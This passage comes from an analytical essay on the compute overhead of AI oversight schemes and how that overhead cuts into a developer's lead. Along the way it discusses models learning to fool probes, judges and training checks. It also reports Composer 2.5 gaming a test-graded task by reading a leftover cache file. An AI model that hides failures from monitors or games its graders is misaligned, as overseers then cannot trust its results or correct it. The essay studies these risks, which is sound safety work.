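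All these figures assume that failures are independent, that the check is always right and that a repeated stage can succeed. Independence matters least. If failures were instead fully correlated, a run would be either sound throughout or flawed from the first stage, with the same 35 per cent chance of being sound. A final check would still take 2.87 runs on average, while interval checks would find the flaw after one stage and take 1.19. Late symptoms have a slightly larger effect. If every problem shows up two stages after it begins, the developer has to go back further, and the multiplier for interval checks rises from 1.11 to 1.3.

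An unreliable check can make the scheme look better than it is. If it misses a fifth of the failed stages, compute falls to 1.09 runs because fewer stages are repeated. But if later checks don't find them either, about 20 per cent of finished models contain at least one missed problem. With a single final check that misses a fifth of the flawed runs, 27 per cent of the accepted models are flawed.

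False alarms add to the compute. In one test of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used 100 harmless examples to set a probe's threshold, aiming to keep false alarms below 10 per cent. The rate on new examples was 18.7 per cent. If a training check rejected good stages that often, the compute multiplier for interval checks would rise from 1.11 to 1.37.

The most serious problem is a stage that keeps failing. The average compute for a stage is proportional to 1 divided by its chance of passing, so it doubles at 50 per cent, rises tenfold at 10 per cent and has no limit if the stage can never pass. Rerunning the stage with a new random seed won't help if the data or the reward is causing the failure. Someone then has to find the cause, which can take longer than the training itself.

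Repeating a stage until it passes also selects for models that fool the check. Suppose the check catches 95 per cent of unsound models and never rejects sound ones. If nine attempts in ten produce a sound model, 0.6 per cent of the models that pass are unsound, but if one attempt in ten does, 31 per cent are. A developer that has to repeat a stage many times should therefore trust the eventual pass less.

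### Training the model to pass

Training on an internal signal takes little extra compute if the signal comes from a probe. A probe can score an attempt from activations the model has already produced, so it needs no extra model calls, unlike the judge in debate. Researchers have begun to train models using internal signals. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a model's internal features as rewards for open-ended tasks, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to shape what a model learns in post-training.

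The main uncertainty is whether the signal stays reliable once the model is trained against it. Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker who can trick a model's output has much less control over its internal representations. That argument applies to attackers who control only the input. Training changes the parameters that produce the representations, so the probe's readings could stop matching the model's behavior.

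Probes can become unreliable even without that pressure. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Training on long texts took over ten times as much compute, so they designed probes that transferred better. The new probes still did little against attackers who adapted to them. Reinforcement learning could act like an adaptive attacker, because it keeps whatever raises the reward. For example, the solver that Google DeepMind trained without a critic learned to fool its judge.

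The main training objective can also make checks harder to pass. Hubinger warned that a model trained for human approval might hide how it wins that approval, making it harder for an inspector to be confident that the model was safe.

If relaxed adversarial training raises the chance that a stage passes from 90 to 99 per cent, the average compute per stage falls from 1.11 runs to 1.01. But if half of the extra passes come from models that have learned to hide failures from the check, about 37 per cent of finished models contain a hidden failure after ten stages. To detect this, a developer could keep a second probe out of training and use it only for checks. Running it would add almost no compute, but it would need its own labelled examples, and it would stop being an independent check if the developer used its results as a reward.

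## Post-training's share of compute and the price of an overhead for a whole run

A probe adds almost nothing to a training run, but debate and amplification can multiply the compute for post-training several times over. Their effect on the whole run depends on how much of it is post-training. If a phase takes a share s of a run's compute and a scheme multiplies that phase's compute by m, the multiplier for the whole run is

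M = 1 + s(m − 1)

If post-training is a share s of a run's compute and an oversight scheme multiplies post-training compute by m, the whole run takes 1 − s + s·m times its original compute. With m = 10, that is 1.09 times if post-training is 1 per cent of the original compute, and 5.5 times if it is half.

The same formula gives the largest m that fits a compute budget. If a developer is willing to use 10 per cent more compute on the whole run, m can be as high as 11 when post-training's share is 1 per cent, but only 1.2 when the share is 50 per cent.

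### How the share has grown

In late 2024, post-training could still be a tiny share of a training run's compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2 per cent. This count excludes the compute for the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3. Reinforcement learning took a small fraction of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

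A small share can grow quickly because the growth takes little compute at first. If reinforcement learning is 1 per cent of a run, doing 100 times as much of it only doubles the run's total compute but raises the share to 50 per cent. A further tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5, so the share can't keep growing at that pace for long.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's performance partly to more post-training compute. The largest reported shares come from Cursor, a code-editor company that trains its own coding models from existing pretrained ones. Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied, a marketing agency's site, reports that Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute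 than the base model's pretraining. If the factor of 20 refers to compute and nearly all the post-training was reinforcement learning, post-training took at least about 5 per cent of Composer 1's total compute and more than 50 per cent of Composer 1.5's.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor's own training took 85 per cent of the total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Some of that may not be post-training, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining. Cursor did not have to pay for the original pretraining because it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For a developer in that position, post-training can be nearly all of the training cost, and a scheme that multiplies the cost of post-training by m multiplies the total by almost as much.

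Cursor's models are specialised for coding, so their shares may not apply to general models. Large laboratories rarely disclose how they divide their compute. But in November 2026, Lambert said in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly becoming unaffordable for outsiders, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

### The share that gives the best model

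Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with known solutions. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a best share of about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the smallest compute budget for which that model size is the best choice.

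These figures refer to how often a model solves a puzzle on its first attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, extra reinforcement learning barely helped and extra pretraining often did more. The experiments also used at most about 10^21 operations, far fewer than a frontier run. The results still suggest that post-training's growing share is more than a fashion, because pretraining has diminishing returns.

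The table applies the formula to these shares. The value m = 2.2 matches the estimate for debate per solution trained and the lowest estimate for amplification compared with reinforcement learning.

| Run | Post-training's share | M if m = 2.2 | M if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 1.002 | 1.02 |
| Chess model, 50 million parameters | 20% | 1.24 | 2.8 |
| Chess model, 680 million parameters | 28% | 1.34 | 3.5 |
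| Composer 1.5 | over 50% | over 1.6 | over 5.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | up to 85% | up to 2.0 | up to 8.7 |

The formula assumes that the developer does as much pretraining and post-training as before. The developer could limit the overhead by doing less post-training and more pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. If the same were true of pretraining, the compute needed to reach the original performance would rise by a factor of m^s instead of 1 + s(m − 1). With m = 10 and a post-training share of 50 per cent, the factor would be 3.2 instead of 5.5. The saving is smaller if post-training also teaches something that pretraining cannot, such as honest behaviour on tasks that people find hard to check.

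With a fixed budget, the overhead lowers performance. Epoch AI discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for o1, in which 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 per cent. On that curve, a scheme with m = 10 would lower the score by about 16 percentage points, because the same budget would buy only a tenth as much training. Epoch AI warns that the charts had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since.

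### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently

The share also depends on whether developers count operations or chip time, because pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Pretraining processes long stretches of text at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time moving data while the model writes its attempts, or waiting for the model's code to run or for the longest attempt to finish.

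Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, one operation in reinforcement learning takes about 2 or 4.5 times as much chip time as one in pretraining:

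| Reinforcement learning's share of operations | Share of chip time, factor of 2 | Share of chip time, factor of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 53% |
| 28% | 44% | 64% |
| 50% | 67% | 82% |

Chip time determines the bill and the schedule, so a developer should use the chip-time share for s. DeepSeek's 0.2 per cent is already a share of GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues counted operations instead, because chip time depends heavily on the particular system. The best shares in their experiments would be larger in chip time.

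The multiplier m can also grow if the scheme adds mostly generated text. An ordinary reinforcement learning update takes about five forward passes, one of which generates the answer. If generation takes four times as much chip time per operation as the rest, the update takes 8 units of chip time. Six helper calls that generate text add 24 more, which raises m from 2.2 to 4. Calls that only read an attempt and return a score take much less chip time because the model can process all the text at once, but a judge that writes long reasoning before each verdict loses that advantage.

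### Final runs are a small part of research compute

The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of what a developer spends on research and development. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total research compute at three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the spending the companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

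| Company | Research compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. The MiniMax figure is particularly uncertain because it depends on an estimated cost of $5 million to $51 million for one video model. Without the company's video models, the share is about 12 per cent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of the spending shown in the table, because research jobs often leave chips idle between experiments or after failures.

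*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The shares in the table imply much higher multiples, from 4.4 to 10.4. The older estimate covers the development of individual models, whereas Denain and Wu count all research, so the difference doesn't show how much the ratio has changed.

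If a scheme affects only the final run, it adds little to a developer's total research compute. If half of a run's compute goes to post-training and a scheme multiplies that half by m = 2.2, the whole run takes 1.6 times as much compute. If final runs are 9.6 per cent of research compute, the total rises by 5.8 per cent, or about $290 million on a budget of $5 billion.

However, a developer would probably have to use the scheme in its experiments too. Debate needed trial runs to find a workable word limit, and adding a critic may require different training settings. If half of all other research compute also goes to post-training that uses the scheme, the total rises by 60 per cent, or $3 billion.

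For comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Using the scheme only in the final run would take about as much compute as all of that work, and using it throughout research would take ten times as much. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Regular figures like these would make overheads much easier to estimate.

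A developer that can't buy 60 per cent more compute has to run fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the effect, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If experiments take 1.6 times as much compute on average, a developer can run 1/1.6 as many on the same chips, and its progress slows by about 19 per cent. Over a year, it falls 2.3 months behind a rival with the same resources, and the gap keeps growing for as long as it uses the scheme.

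The model leaves out the time each experiment takes. A team that waits for each result before designing the next experiment can run 36 ten-day experiments in a year, but only 18 if the scheme adds ten days of serial work to each one.

### Converting a multiplier into months of lead

Software improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that compute falls g-fold each year, a developer with a fixed budget and a whole-run multiplier of M can reach the same performance as a rival after waiting

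months = 12 · ln M / ln g

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The paper combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale and describes its estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. At that rate (g = 6), a multiplier of 1.09 takes 0.6 months to make up and one of 5.5 takes 11.4 months.

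The formula puts a number on Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, which depends on the developer's lead. If the developer is six months ahead, it can afford any M below 6^0.5, or about 2.4. The limit on m then depends on post-training's share:

| Post-training's share | Largest m before a six-month lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 1% | 146 |
| 20% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 85% | 2.7 |

If post-training's share of compute is 1 per cent, almost any of the schemes would pass. At 50 per cent, debate passes if m is 2.2 but fails if slower learning raises m to 8.9, the illustrative figure for Google DeepMind's experiment. These limits cover only compute, and any serial delay would also use up part of the six months.

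The right value of g is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for a much higher rate for developers catching up to performance others have already reached. One commenter considers 60 an overestimate but also thinks 3 is too low. Developers who follow others can learn from published methods and train on a leader's outputs, so their compute needs should fall faster than the leader's. For the leader, the catch-up rate mainly determines how soon rivals match its performance.

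Compute budgets also grow. Josh You (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the compute available for a training run also grew fourfold a year, the developer would make up for the overhead as quickly as if g were 24. The table shows the wait in months for each case.

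| Whole-run multiplier | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 24 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5.5 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

However, training runs may grow more slowly than spending. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to comments by its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, which supports using a formula in which better software makes up for the overhead. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is a reason to worry more about a scheme that slows experiments than about one that enlarges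 the final run.

Progress may also be faster now than when Epoch AI made its estimate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If better software caused this, g is probably above 6 and the waits are shorter. But larger training runs also improve prediction. As Kaplan points out, the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about progress in the phase where most oversight schemes add work.

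Instead of waiting, a developer can move compute from other research to the final run, which is easier when final runs are a small part of the total. If final runs use 9.6 per cent of research compute, a run with M = 1.6 takes about 6 per cent of the compute that other research would have used. By Greenblatt's formula, that slows software progress by 3 per cent, or 11 days over a year, compared with a wait of 3.1 months. With M = 5.5, other research loses 48 per cent of its compute and progress slows by 25 per cent, or three months over a year, compared with a wait of 11.4 months. At MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, a run with M = 5.5 would take 124 per cent of the company's research compute, so the company would have to wait or raise more money.

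The largest developers may be able to afford the final run even with a high multiplier. With Denain and Wu's method, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million at a utilisation of 25 per cent and $2 per GPU-hour. Multiplying that by 5.5 gives about $1.2 billion, or 12 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Reinforcement learning's lower utilisation would raise the cost. With the multiplier, the run would also need about 620 million GPU-hours, or more than eight months on 100,000 GPUs.

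### More attempts or more work per attempt

A larger share for post-training increases oversight's overhead for the whole run only if m stays the same. But, as with amplification, m falls as ordinary post-training includes more graders and other extra model calls.

The outcome depends on why the share grew. Let P be the compute for pretraining, n the number of attempts in post-training, b the ordinary compute for each attempt and k the compute that the scheme adds to each. The scheme then adds this fraction to the whole run:

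n·k / (P + n·b)

The fraction rises with the number of attempts (n) and falls with the amount of ordinary work per attempt (b). Suppose post-training starts at 10 per cent of a run and the scheme adds 1.2 times the ordinary compute for an attempt. The table compares two ways post-training could grow to 50 per cent of its run.

| Case | Post-training's share | m | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 2.2 | 1.12 |
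| Nine times as many attempts | 50% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Nine times the ordinary work per attempt, same k | 50% | 1.13 | 1.07 |

Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 describes both kinds of growth. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, which probably means many more attempts, and single attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Longer attempts raise b, but they don't lower the relative overhead of oversight if a critic or monitor has to read everything, because k then grows in proportion to length. If k also grew ninefold in the last row of the table, M would be 1.6 again.

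Existing graders reduce the overhead. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a reward model or a language model judges new answers. A developer that already runs the judge only has to add the critic to train with debate. Cursor's training also included extra model calls. When an attempt contained a mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and trained the model towards the answers it gave with the hint.

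These discounts probably don't outweigh the growth in the number and length of attempts. The baseline in the debate estimate already includes a judge call, but m is still 2.2 because the critic needs its own training. Amplification benefits more, since some of its helper calls could replace calls to an existing grader.

A developer may also need the expensive schemes for only part of post-training, since debate has no advantage where a program can check the answers. If only a fraction w of post-training needs the scheme, the formula becomes

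M = 1 + s·w·(m − 1)

If post-training takes 50 per cent of compute and w is 20 per cent, M is 1.12 for m = 2.2 and 1.9 for m = 10. Most of Cursor's reported growth was in coding, where tests can grade much of the work. General models also need training on tasks such as giving advice or writing reports, which raises w.

Even training graded by tests needs some oversight. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, using tests as the grader. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's signature by working out the format of a leftover cache file. Cursor's staff found such shortcuts with monitoring agents. A monitor that reads each attempt once adds about one forward pass to the five that an ordinary update takes, so m is 1.2. Using it on all of post-training would add 10 per cent to the compute of a run that is half post-training.
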